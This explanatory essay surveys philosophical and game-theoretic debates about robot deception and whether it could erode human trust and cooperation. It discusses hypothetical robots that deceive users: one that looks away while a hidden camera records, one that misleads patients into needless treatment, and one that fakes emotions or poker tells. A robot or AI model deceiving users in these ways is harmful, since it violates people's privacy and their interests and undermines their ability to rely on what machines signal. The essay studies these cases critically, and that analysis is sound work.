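# Deceptive robots and human cooperation: whether machine deception can damage the social practices that rest on trust

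## What counts as deception by a robot

Researchers in robot ethics and human-robot interaction use the term "robot deception" for cases in which a machine's words, movements or appearance give someone a false impression of the world or of the machine itself. In an example that recurs in the literature, a companion robot with a head and two eyes shares a home with its owner. At a private moment it turns its head away, and the owner feels unobserved, but its camera is mounted elsewhere on the body and keeps recording. The example goes back to *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), an essay by Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues on the privacy harms of home robots.

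Robots with some of the features needed for deception are already on sale. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say mobile household robots with more sophisticated sensors are increasingly common, and they list unsolicited data collection among the risks. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) say humanlike features are one reason social robots threaten privacy more than ordinary smart home devices do.

The owner's loss is easy to see, but such designs, if common in homes, might also harm cooperation among people, including people who have never met the robot. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that they could, because repeated deception would weaken the shared expectation that others will mostly be truthful. Testing that claim requires first deciding which robot behaviour counts as deception, and writers on the subject disagree about that.

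### Why robots look, hesitate and seem to feel

A robot is usually defined as a machine with a body, sensors that take in its surroundings and actuators that act on them. A social robot is designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways, for instance by responding to touch or holding a conversation. It need not look human. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, give the example of Paro, a robot baby seal whose responses some people find soothing. Other social robots, such as NAO and Pepper, have a stylised human shape, and a few imitate humans very closely.

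Designers add humanlike signals because people respond to them. Gaze is the best-studied case. The human eye has a large white area that shows others where a person is looking, and people constantly use gaze to make contact, point at things, and check that they are attending to the same object. *Social Eye Gaze in Human-Robot Interaction* (Admoni and Scassellati, 2017) reviews attempts to make robots use gaze in these ways. A tutoring robot may make frequent eye contact to express attention to a pupil, while a robot on an assembly line may do better to look at the part that it and the worker are handling. Designers can also make a robot hesitate and glance aside to suggest thought. Moving eyes need extra motors, which add cost, so simpler robots such as NAO have fixed eyes and turn the whole head.

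People's eyes both see and show where their attention is, but an engineer can assign these functions to separate parts of a robot. Sætra points out that a robot need not use its "eyes" for seeing at all, and the camera case depends on this separation.

Signs of life and feeling work in a similar way. In *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies and found many such signs. One team programmed the robot NAO to sway slightly when silent, so that it seemed to breathe. Some robot pets had a simulated heartbeat. A robot called Ryan said it was feeling hungry.

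### Whether deception needs an intention

An engineer can make a robot sway without trying to fool anyone. The main dispute over definitions is whether the swaying can still count as deception.

Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, define deception strictly, as "the intentional creation of false beliefs". Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, report that Sorell and Draper apply the word only where a robot's design misleads people into taking it for a real human or animal. By this definition, the robot seal Paro is not deceptive, because it can comfort someone without anyone intentionally making them believe it is a real seal.

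That position has two requirements, one about intention and one about the content of the false belief. The second has an odd result for the camera robot. Its owner never doubts that it is a robot, so the turned head does not count as deception even if a designer planned it to get better footage. Without the second requirement, the planned version counts as deception. An accidental version still does not, as when an engineer copies human gaze because users like it and nobody thinks about where the camera points.

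Sharkey and Sharkey want the accidental version in. They look at the person deceived, and hold that someone who believes a robot cares about them is being deceived whether or not anyone meant them to believe it. Philosophers offer some support for separating the two. Sissela Bok, whom they cite, ties intention to lying but not to deception: a misinformed speaker who passes on a falsehood in good faith has not lied, though the listener may still end up deceived. Their main evidence, though, comes from examples:

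- **Animal mimicry and camouflage.** The Sharkeys cite the viceroy butterfly, on the traditional account an edible species that birds avoid because it looks like the inedible monarch. That account is out of date: David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported in 1991 that birds find the viceroy distasteful too. Another of the Sharkeys' examples, the peppered moth, makes the point more safely. In polluted areas its black form came to dominate, because predators have more trouble seeing it. Evolution produced the colouring, and no moth intends anything by it.
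- **Doll therapy.** Carers give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia to stir memories and prompt conversation. Many of the patients take the doll for a living infant: they offer it food, and would let it have their bed for the night. The manufacturers had designed a children's toy.
- **Paro.** Its makers wanted a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet. Some users nevertheless come away with the illusion that it has a mind.

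The moth is a better example of deception without intention than the doll. Its colouring spread because it misleads predators, which is a reason to call it deceptive even though no intention is involved. Nothing similar explains a doll's face, so one could just as well say that the person with dementia is mistaken about the doll and that nobody deceived them. A definition based only on the resulting belief has trouble distinguishing such a mistake from deception.

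The definition is also very broad. *Are social robots inherently deceptive?* (Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar one, under which deception is a mismatch between people's ordinary mental model of a robot and the scientific one. The team adapted a standard psychological test to a robot that was neither social nor humanoid, and people readily credited it with mental states such as false beliefs, without a misleading story to prompt them. The study was exploratory, and the team treats the result as provisional. If it holds up, almost any moving machine will deceive somebody under this definition, and the word "deception" will no longer distinguish the designs that people worry about.

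### Three conditions and three kinds

Philosophers usually define deception by what the deceiver believes and intends, but a robot may mislead people about whether it has beliefs and intentions at all. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, tries to define deception without referring to mental states. He starts from an account of robot speech by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell. On their account, conversation depends on shared expectations, mainly that speakers will be truthful and relevant, and a speaker deceives by violating these expectations to serve some further goal. Even a true statement can deceive if its purpose is to distract.

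Danaher extends the idea from speech to gesture and appearance. Robotic deception, on his definition, occurs when

1. a robot uses a signal, such as a statement or a humanlike cue;
2. this use violates the expectations that people normally attach to the signal, most often because it is false or misleading;
3. the violation serves an ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to a third party.

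The planned camera robot meets all three conditions. The turned head is the signal, people expect someone who has turned away not to be watching, and the footage serves whoever wants it, perhaps a company seeking marketing information. A therapy doll probably fails the third condition, since nobody gains from the patient's mistake about it (unless the patient's own comfort counts as an ulterior end). The accidental camera robot is harder to classify because the wording leaves open whether the third condition requires intent. A company may well profit from the recordings, but nobody arranged the head movement for that purpose.

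The three conditions also do not require the signal to fool anyone. Sætra, however, uses "deception" only for attempts that succeed and calls failed attempts "deceptive behaviour".

Danaher then sorts deception by what the signal is about.

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot gives a patient a misleading picture of their health to tempt them into treatment they do not need.
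- **Superficial state deception** concerns a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. A robot with no feelings looks sad while it delivers bad news.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or state that the robot has. The turned head with the running camera is the standard example.

Earlier writers tended to treat the last two as one. Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, call both dishonest anthropomorphism, the use of humanlike features to give a false impression of what a robot is or does. Danaher replies that each can occur without the other. A robot with working eyes may look away while a second camera films, and a robot with dummy eyes may appear to watch someone while seeing nothing. He separates them because he thinks they differ morally, so much so that he doubts whether most superficial state deception should be called deception.

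Sætra doubts that signaling a capacity the robot lacks can be separated from concealing one it has, because he argues that doing the first always does the second. His best example is a robot that could answer at once but holds its chin and appears to ponder. The gesture suggests a human kind of effort that the robot isn't making and hides how fast it can reason, so it belongs in both categories. His other examples are weaker. For instance, he says that a robot faking empathy conceals its lack of empathy, but Danaher's definition of hidden state deception requires a concealed capacity or state, and a lack is not one in any ordinary sense. The objection therefore shows that some signals belong in both categories, but many still belong in only one.

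*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots and informed consent, groups the superficial and hidden kinds together as deception about the robot's internal state. It argues that Danaher emphasizes betrayed expectations and so describes the effects of a robot's other deceptions poorly.

### Full and partial deception

Sætra's own classification starts from those effects and has two categories, based on the state of the person being deceived. **Full deception** occurs when someone believes, consciously and subconsciously, that the machine is not a machine. **Partial deception** occurs when someone knows it is a machine but cannot help reacting to it as if it were alive. Sætra compares this to the way a poster of eyes reduces antisocial behaviour, although nobody thinks the poster can see. He is more interested in partial deception, which is much easier to produce. People seldom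 mistake a present-day robot for a person or an animal, except in a brief encounter or when illness has affected their judgement.

Partial deception covers people who hold no false belief, a case the Sharkeys' account barely addresses. However, Sætra defines deception as any action that misleads, and it is not obvious that a woman who strokes a robot cat, knowing what it is, has been misled about anything. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher quotes, say that such emotional reactions are immediate and require no false beliefs, which they take as a reason not to call this deception. Sætra answers that the reaction is involuntary, so one cannot dismiss it as make-believe the person has chosen.

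Disclosure does not settle the matter. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, grade machines by what they claim about themselves. Level 0 makes no humanlike claim. At Level 1 a machine has humanlike features but reminds users that it is just a robot. At Level 2 it speaks as an "I" with aims of its own, and at Level 3 it professes emotions or a lasting self. Level 1 is still a form of deception in their scheme, reminders included, because the features go on working on the user. (They also count unintended humanlike design as deception, while quoting a definition of deception as a deliberate act, so the dispute over intention runs through the middle of their paper.)

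Studies of dementia care suggest that people can move between full and partial deception. In one study that Wang and colleagues review, a participant took a robot cat for a robot on some days and for a real cat on others, depending partly on whether it purred and seemed to breathe. In another, a man told Paro that he loved it and, while scratching its tummy, remarked that its batteries were in there. Wang and colleagues explain this wavering with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive judgement from slow, reflective reasoning. People intuitively judge a moving, purring object to be alive. Reflection normally corrects that judgement, and Wang and colleagues propose that deception occurs when it does not.

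On that proposal, a user who makes the correction and still enjoys the robot is not deceived. Sætra would call the same user partially deceived if the emotional response persists. The difference matters a good deal for his larger argument. If the harm required full deception, it would be confined to a small and mostly vulnerable group, but partial deception could affect nearly everyone who deals with a social robot.

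### Who the deceiver is

Sætra argues that when a robot appears to deceive someone, the deceiver is, strictly speaking, a human being. The robot can only be the tool of deception, and he compares it to an elaborate costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. Responsibility lies with the people who produce the robot, distribute it or put it to use. They remain responsible even if it behaves unpredictably, because they chose to build a machine that they could not predict. Sætra also drops the requirement that deception be intentional, so on his view a company can deceive people without meaning to.

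Danaher allows that a sufficiently autonomous robot might have deceptive goals of its own, though he too expects that such goals will often come from designers and manufacturers. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, a question he names after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote another man's love letters.

In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) distinguish "anthropomorphism", the human qualities that users perceive in a robot, from "anthropomimesis", the humanlike features that developers build into it. They would hold the user more responsible when the perception is peculiar to that user, and the designer more responsible when it follows directly from heavy imitation of humans. A designer may still be responsible for a robot with few humanlike features if its users are children or people with cognitive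 impairments.

The people who deploy a robot can change the impression it gives without changing its hardware. In one of the dementia studies that Wang and colleagues review, residents met Sanne, a floor-cleaning robot with a nose and ears. Staff introduced it seven times as a floor cleaner, six times as a cat and five times as "it". When a resident who had heard "cat" took Sanne for one, both the manufacturer and the person who introduced it had contributed to the false impression.

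## Why cooperation depends on honest signals

A resident who mistakes a robot floor cleaner for a cat may come to no harm, and her mistake doesn't harm her neighbours. The argument that such mistakes could damage cooperation more widely depends on the premise that people can cooperate only because most of what they tell and show one another is true.

Game theorists and philosophers defend different versions of the premise that cooperation depends on honest signals. Game theorists argue that people have an incentive to cooperate only if they can find out, or safely guess, whether others will do their part. Philosophers argue that practices such as promising exist only while enough people keep to the rules. Sætra draws on both versions when he argues that deceptive robots could do lasting harm, but the two allow for very different amounts of lying.

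### Partners who meet again

The usual model of the incentive problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single game, defecting is better whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Two self-interested players therefore end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

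Repetition can change this. Suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability *w*, and that each of them cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. Someone who cooperates throughout gets 3 points a round, which comes to 3/(1 − *w*) on average over the whole relationship. Someone who defects from the start gets 5 points once and 1 point a round after that, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when

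3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is the drop from the cheat's payoff to the payoff under punishment. A chance of one half is a low requirement, since the players then expect only two rounds in total. The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who always defect also have no reason to change.

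Tit for tat is a milder strategy, best known for winning the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Because the punishment is milder, the relationship must be somewhat longer to deter defection. Someone who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperating gets 5 points followed by 0, instead of 3 followed by 3, which is worse only if *w* is above two thirds.

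Both strategies depend on players noticing defections. Suppose a victim notices each one with probability *q* and otherwise carries on as before. The threshold for permanent withdrawal is then 1/(1 + *q*). It stays at one half if victims notice every defection, rises to two thirds if they notice half, and passes 90% if they notice one in ten. If they notice none, no relationship is long enough to sustain cooperation. False alarms also do damage. A tit-for-tat player who wrongly thinks her partner has defected will retaliate, he will retaliate in turn, and the quarrel can go on indefinitely.

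The owner of the camera robot has a *q* close to zero, so she has no reason to punish anybody.

### The cost of checking

Even visible defections take effort to notice. A buyer may need a lot of time to work out whether an online seller has sent a genuine article or a fake. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) treat trust as a way of saving this effort, and define trusting a partner as checking less often what the partner has done. This definition separates trust from cooperation, which many earlier models did not. It also applies to both people and machines, because an observer can count checks without knowing anyone's state of mind.

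The model has a population of 100 players who meet in pairs for 50 rounds at a time and tend to copy whichever strategies score well. Checking on a partner lowers a player's score, in most of the analysis by a quarter of what a player gains from a round of mutual cooperation. Players who always cooperate or always defect never check, while tit-for-tat players check every round. A fourth type, the trust-based cooperator, starts with tit for tat, but once her partner has made three more cooperative moves than defections, she checks only one round in four on average. If she catches a defection, she goes back to tit for tat for good. The fifth type exploits her by cooperating until she starts checking less often and defecting from then on.

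In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based cooperation became the most common strategy at intermediate checking costs. Adding the two trust-based types, including the exploiter, raised overall cooperation at every cost the team examined, although constant defectors were the largest group when the cost was very high. Trust also helped when players sometimes defected by accident. A single accidental defection ends cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, whereas a trusting player doesn't react to one in a round she doesn't check. In coordination games without accidental defections, trust made little difference because unconditional cooperators already do well.

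Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment with a repeated investment game. Investors checked what their partner had done less often when they had to pay for the information than when it was free, and when they had to pay, they checked even less often in later rounds.

So trust can survive among partners who set out to abuse it, but how much these exploiters take depends on how far people relax their checks. The model's payoff formula implies that, of the remaining 47 rounds, an exploiter can exploit about four against someone who checks one round in four, and about 21 against someone who checks one in twenty-five. In the prisoner's dilemma, the more relaxed kind of trust reduced cooperation.

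The model assumes that a player who pays for a check always learns the truth, and this assumption matters a great deal for robots. The camera robot's owner checks in the way people ordinarily check whether someone is watching them, but she gets the wrong answer, and more checking of the same kind would not help her.

### Trusting strangers

People often have no record of a stranger's past behavior and will not meet the stranger again, so they have to rely on how honest strangers are in general. The following example uses invented figures to show what happens if robots change the average level of honesty.

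Suppose that trusting a stranger gains someone 2 points if the stranger honours the trust and loses her 6 if the stranger betrays it. If a fraction *h* of strangers are honest, trusting pays when

2*h* − 6(1 − *h*) ≥ 0, or *h* ≥ 75%.

Suppose also that humans are honest 90% of the time and robots 40%. If robots make up a share *x* of all encounters and nobody can tell which partners are robots, the average honesty is 90% − 50%·*x*. It falls to 75% when *x* reaches 30%.

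| Robots' share of encounters | Average honesty | Gain per encounter from trusting everyone | Gain per encounter from trusting humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 85% | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 75% | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 70% | −0.40 | 0.72 |

When robots make up more than 30% of encounters, a sensible person who can't tell them from humans stops trusting strangers. Honest humans then lose her business and her help, though they have done nothing to deserve it. If she can recognise robots, she can refuse to trust them and still gain 1.2 points on average from each human she meets. Her total gain falls only because she meets fewer humans. If people can spot half of the robots, they benefit from trusting everyone else until robots make up about 46% of encounters.

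The sudden collapse at 30% is a product of giving everyone the same stakes. Someone who stands to lose only 2 points needs just half of all strangers to be honest, while someone who stands to lose 18 needs nine in ten. In a real population, the people with most to lose would withdraw first and the rest would follow gradually. The example also assumes that robots really are less honest than people. If they were more honest, mixing them in would make trust pay better. (Disguise need not reduce cooperation in the short run either, since some experiments have found people cooperating more with a bot that hides what it is.)

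The most important factor in the example is whether people can tell robots from humans. Someone who knows she is dealing with a robot can use the last column, however strongly she reacts to its face. Most of what Sætra calls partial deception fits this description. The arithmetic is therefore a better argument against machines that pass for people, for instance on the telephone, than against a robot seal. Extending it to the seal would require showing that a bad experience with an obvious robot also makes people trust one another less.

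### Believing by default

Few people work out odds before believing what they hear. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), the communication researcher Timothy Levine describes his truth-default theory, which holds that people passively accept what others tell them and do not consider deception until something prompts them to. This prompt, which he calls a trigger, might be an apparent motive to lie or an experimenter's question about honesty.

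He thinks this habit serves people well where most communication is honest and being fooled does little harm. The same two factors determine whether trust is worthwhile in the example of the strangers. Someone who believes everything she is told will be right exactly as often as others tell the truth, and she saves the effort of checking. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for general readers, Levine concludes that communication would bog down if people had to verify every piece of information before accepting it.

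Part of the evidence comes from hundreds of experiments in which people tried to sort true statements from false ones. They were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and they tended to believe the statements even when they knew some were lies. Levine's favourite example is that psychologists often have a research assistant pose as another participant, and real participants almost never suspect it. Levine also reports, from work with Hee Sun Park and others, that people outside the laboratory discover most lies afterwards, from evidence or a confession, and very few by watching the speaker.

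Suspicion can weaken people's default of believing others. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports an experiment in which participants judged three statements about sexual harassment. Most of those who had no background information believed all three. Participants who learned of a possible motive to lie believed the statements less, unless the statement was of high quality.

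Some researchers dispute that people start from unthinking belief. They propose that people work as adaptive lie detectors, reasoning from whatever information they have in a broadly Bayesian way and leaning towards belief because it is usually the best guess. Levine and Street compare the two accounts in *Lie–truth judgments* and find that they share many predictions about behaviour. Their predictions about robots may differ. If people reason from what they know about a source, they should adjust as they learn what robots do, but if they need a trigger to become suspicious, a robot that never gives them one could mislead them for a long time. However, Levine developed his theory of default belief for humans talking to humans, and it's an open question whether people extend the same default to a machine.

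People seem to trust the internet less. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. This suggests that people can be warier in one setting than in another. It also gives an idea of the harm lost trust does, because people cannot use true information that they reject.

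### Why gaze is hard to fake

Human gaze is a fairly honest signal because people have to point their eyes at something to see it clearly, whereas they can say anything. From infancy, people rely on gaze for joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know that they do. A parent and child need joint attention to learn a word together, and two people need it to carry a table through a door.

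The psychologist Michael Tomasello has argued that human eyes are suited to this kind of cooperation. In a study he published with Brian Hare and others in 2007, an experimenter looked up at the ceiling with the eyes, the head, or both. Great apes mostly followed the head, while human infants mostly followed the eyes. Tomasello argues that eyes that are easy to read show others what their owner is interested in, which benefits the owner only if others usually respond by helping rather than, for example, by getting to food first. The anatomical part of this idea is disputed, since Juan Perea-García and colleagues reported in 2019 that chimpanzees' eyes are conspicuous too.

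A robot's camera need not be in its eyes, so the hardware doesn't guarantee that its gaze shows what it is attending to, and the user has to rely on the designer for that. Joint attention can still work well if the designer makes the robot look at whatever it is processing. But people learned to read eyes from creatures that see only where their eyes point, so they have little reason to suspect a robot's gaze in particular.

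### What makes a promise possible

Unlike gaze, a promise carries information only if people have agreed on rules for it. David Hume argues this in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), using the example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by bringing in the two harvests together. But the farmer whose corn ripens later expects no gratitude for helping first, so he does not help, and both lose their harvests.

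Hume doubts that anyone could cure the farmers of their selfishness, but they can adopt a form of words, "I promise", by which a speaker accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to perform. This penalty is the permanent withdrawal of cooperation from the repeated game, with a public signal attached. Without the convention, Hume argues, the words would mean nothing, because no private act of mind, such as a resolution or a wish, could create an obligation. Someone who says "I promise" while secretly intending not to perform is still bound, because others rely on the words and cannot see the intention.

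If a promise depends on a publicly recognized sign, such as the words "I promise", a robot's lack of intentions does not by itself prevent it from making one. But a robot may not care whether anyone trusts it again, so the convention gives it no motive to keep its promise unless the loss of trust harms the company behind it. Users can only impose that loss if they know which company to blame.

In his *Groundwork* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a man who needs money and can get it only by promising to repay it, which he knows he will never be able to do. Kant asks what would happen if everyone in difficulty did the same. Nobody would believe such promises, people "would ridicule all such statements as vain pretences" (Project Gutenberg translation), and the man could no longer get money by making one. His plan works only because others do not follow it. Kant concludes that people who break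 a moral rule want everyone else to keep it and an exception for themselves.

Kant is testing whether a plan could be a law for everyone, and a false promise fails that test even if it damages nothing. He is not predicting that lying will destroy promising, and he distinguishes the moral rule from the prudent advice not to lie in case it ruins one's credit. A company that designs a robot to exploit people's trust in friendly faces resembles Kant's borrower, since it relies on other faces being mostly sincere. That may be a good reason to condemn the design, but it is not evidence that anyone's trust will decline.

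In *Two Concepts of Rules*, John Rawls (1955) defines a practice as an activity with rules that set out roles, moves, penalties and so on, and argues that the practice comes before the acts within it. Running across a field and sliding into a bag counts as stealing a base only in a game of baseball. Similarly, saying "I promise" counts as promising only where the practice of promising already exists. The purpose of that practice is to let people plan ahead, so a person who makes a promise gives up the freedom to decide later whether keeping it would be best on the whole.

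Rawls also discusses W. D. Ross's objection to the view, attributed to some utilitarians, that one should keep promises because each broken promise seriously damages the practice of promising. Ross argued that a person who breaks a promise certainly harms his own reputation but may barely affect the practice. And if a son makes a promise to his dying father that nobody else knows about, breaking it can't affect the practice at all, yet the promise seems as binding as any other. Rawls replies that the practice never allowed the son to weigh the consequences case by case. He doesn't claim that the damage is greater than Ross thinks, so he offers no support for the idea that a single deception, by a person or a robot, weakens the practice.

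He does describe how systematic deception could ruin an institution. Under his imagined practice of "telishment", officials may secretly frame an innocent person during a crime wave if they think it would benefit society. Citizens who knew of this would not know whether a convicted man was guilty or whether to feel sorry for him, and they would wonder whether they might be next. The practice would cast doubt on every conviction, including the sound ones. In the mixed encounters, honest strangers come under doubt in the same way as the convictions of guilty people do under telishment.

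Rawls's account also suggests a way to shield a practice from robots. People could decline to count a machine's words as promises, just as a spectator who runs onto the field has not stolen a base. A robot's false "promise" would then be a product defect and would break no rule that binds people. This works only where people can tell that the speaker is a machine.

### Why people value truthfulness for its own sake

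In *Lying* (1978), a book about deception in general, Sissela Bok compares trust to air and water, which everybody uses and anybody can pollute. She argues that a liar tends to overlook this because he focuses on his own good reasons and underestimates the wider damage. She therefore asks people to consider a lie from the point of view of those it would deceive, and to start from a presumption against lying. The comparison with pollution answers Ross better than the claim that every lie does serious harm, because lies could do damage together even if most did little alone, just as a million cars pollute a city's air though no single car makes a noticeable difference. But the comparison doesn't establish how much lying a society can absorb.

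In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams imagines a simple society in which people know different things because they are in different places. Someone up a tree, for example, can see a predator that those on the ground cannot. The group does better if its members pool what they know, which requires two virtues that Williams calls Accuracy, taking care to get things right, and Sincerity, saying what one believes. Yet each member would do best by learning from the others while keeping useful information to himself. Williams doubts that people could sustain truthfulness if they valued it only for its benefits, because they would abandon it whenever it stopped benefiting them. He argues that they must come to value it for its own sake.

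If Williams is right, the repeated game doesn't fully explain honesty. People often tell the truth to strangers they will never meet again, even when they face no threat of punishment. This makes trust more robust than incentives alone would make it, because people brought up to be truthful won't start lying as soon as it benefits them. It could also make a loss of trust harder to reverse, since restoring the incentives would not by itself restore people's commitment to telling the truth.

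### How much lying a practice can survive

Social practices that rest on trust already survive a great deal of lying. In *A few prolific liars in Japan*, Daiku, Serota and Levine (2021) asked 305 students how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The students reported 904 lies, an average of nearly three each, but 37% reported none and the 11% who reported six or more accounted for 59% of the total. In an earlier survey of 1,000 American adults by Serota and others, the distribution was even more uneven, with 60% reporting no lies and about 5% telling half of all the lies. These figures are self-reported, and Daiku and colleagues had to exclude one student who reported more than 10,000 lies. The pattern in their study was still uneven when they looked only at students who were confident of their answers.

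Several things limit the damage from this amount of lying. A person who tells three lies a day also says many true things. If a few people do most of the lying, their acquaintances can learn to discount what they say. People also often restrict their distrust to one subject. Sætra observes that someone who praises every outfit a partner tries on loses credibility as a judge of outfits, though not necessarily as a person.

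Deception also doesn't reduce trust while it stays hidden. The owner who never learns about the second camera loses privacy, but she goes on trusting her robot and other people, so the culture of trust is intact. Trust falls only if people discover that deception is common. It falls in general only if they also can't tell which sources, subjects or settings are affected, as the citizens under telishment could not tell which convictions were sound. If they can tell, they withdraw only from the affected ones.

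Robots could bring this about faster than human liars do. Even a prolific human liar reaches a limited circle, whereas a manufacturer can install the same misleading gesture in every unit it sells, and an update could change them all overnight. Mass production also makes a robot's deception easier to contain than a human stranger's once somebody exposes it, because a warning about one unit applies to every other unit of that model.

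## The argument that deceptive robots erode trust

In a 2021 paper, Sætra examines how robot deception affects the rest of society in the long run, while most writers on the subject focus on the person interacting with the robot. He doesn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People cooperate widely, even with strangers, because they expect others to be truthful, both in what they say and in the signals they give about their feelings and abilities.
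2. Social robots trigger these expectations, partly involuntarily, even in people who know they are dealing with a machine.
3. Designers have many incentives to make robots send false signals, so people will meet such signals again and again.
4. Repeated deception makes people less trusting, because individuals learn from it and because it changes the culture (and eventually perhaps the biology) of the group.
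5. People lose trust in one another as well as in robots.
6. Widespread deception by robots will therefore weaken the culture of trust and the cooperation that rests on it.

Sætra states the conclusion with varying confidence. In the abstract, he writes that robot deception "has the potential" to do this damage, while in the discussion he writes that repeated deception "will erode this trust". He also says that researchers have yet to establish the size of the effect and will have to look beyond single users and pairs to do so. He has no data of his own, so his conclusion is a hypothesis with two proposed mechanisms.

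He limits the argument mainly to modern Western societies, because levels of trust and deception vary between cultures. In some markets, for example, a seller who names an inflated price betrays nobody, since buyers expect it and haggle. This example creates a difficulty for him, because if everyone came to expect robots to fake sympathy, the faking would no longer betray anyone. People would ignore robots' faces, but they need not feel cheated or think worse of each other.

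The first three premises are fairly easy to accept. The doubtful steps are that people learn distrust from robots' deception, and that they extend this distrust to other people.

### Learning from betrayal

The first mechanism is ordinary learning. Someone whose trust is betrayed will be slower to trust next time. Sætra thinks a culture's level of trust can change within a generation, because it depends on how much its members trust. He adds that strong biological reactions make betrayals hard to forget.

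How much a betrayal lowers someone's trust in strangers depends on what they think it is evidence of. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman has dealt with 200 strangers and 180 of them were honest, so she expects honesty 90% of the time. If a robot then deceives her and she counts it as one more dishonest stranger, her estimate falls to 180/201, still almost 90%. It would take 40 such deceptions, with no honest dealings in between, to lower her estimate to 75%, the level at which trusting strangers stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. If she remembers each robot betrayal so vividly that she gives it the weight of five ordinary ones, eight are enough. But if she treats the deceptions as evidence only about robots, no number of them changes what she expects of people.

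She also has to notice the deception, which the owner of the camera robot never does. Partial deception is a harder case because there may be nothing to find out. A man who strokes a robot seal while talking about its batteries already knows it is a machine, so he can't discover this later.

He could still learn distrust from bad results. Suppose a shop robot's friendly manner repeatedly leads him to buy things he regrets. He may become wary of friendly salespeople, including human ones, without ever thinking that a robot deceived him. This requires bad results that he notices, and a comforting robot seal produces none. So users can probably learn distrust from unnoticed partial deception only where someone uses it against their interests. For the unnoticed cases, Sætra relies on a slower, evolutionary process rather than on learning.

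The learning mechanism also presupposes that people trust robots in a sense that allows betrayal. Philosophers often distinguish trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Sætra's working definition of trust, which is expecting someone to do as expected, covers both attitudes. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025), a paper in *Philosophy and Technology*, examines whether trust, as distinct from reliance, applies to robots. If people only rely on them, a deceptive robot is like an unreliable car, and people don't trust strangers less because a car broke down. Sætra's best answer would be that robots with faces and voices provoke social reactions that cars mostly don't, so users may feel betrayed whether or not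 philosophers think they should.

### Why distrust might spread to people

Sætra draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland to explain why people would stop trusting each other, and not just robots. Churchland writes in *Braintrust* (2011) that when institutions become unreliable or corrupt, people withdraw their trust, with "suspicion of strangers, familiars, and even family members becoming the standard". Sætra stresses that this withdrawal is general and need not be limited to whatever corrupted the institutions. He infers that dealings with robots "will have spillover effects" on dealings between people, though in the next sentence he says only that exploiting trust in robots "might" reduce trust between humans.

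The weaker wording fits his evidence better. Churchland is writing about established institutions, and corruption in a court or a police force would spread distrust for reasons that don't apply to a household robot. When courts fail, cheats go unpunished and more people cheat. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle have also argued that people treat officials' conduct as evidence about others in general, so if even the police take bribes, people expect no better of strangers. Neither reason applies to a robot seal, because it doesn't weaken the courts or hold public office. Churchland's point applies better to robots that do institutional work. A hospital robot that talked patients into needless treatment would give them a reason to doubt the hospital, and perhaps its human doctors too.

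Sætra's view that the deceiver is always a human being suggests another way deceptive robots could erode trust between people, since an owner who finds the second camera learns that a human being deceived her. But this mainly gives her reason to distrust the manufacturer. Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests similarly gave drivers good reason to distrust carmakers but hardly any to distrust their neighbours.

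Sætra also argues that robots can damage the signals people use with each other. Human poker players give off signs of bluffing that they cannot fully control, and their opponents profit from reading these signs. A designer could leave the signs out of a poker-playing robot, or make the robot produce them when it isn't bluffing. He says that exploiting such signals reduces their value for humans and makes it potentially harmful to respond to them in the usual way.

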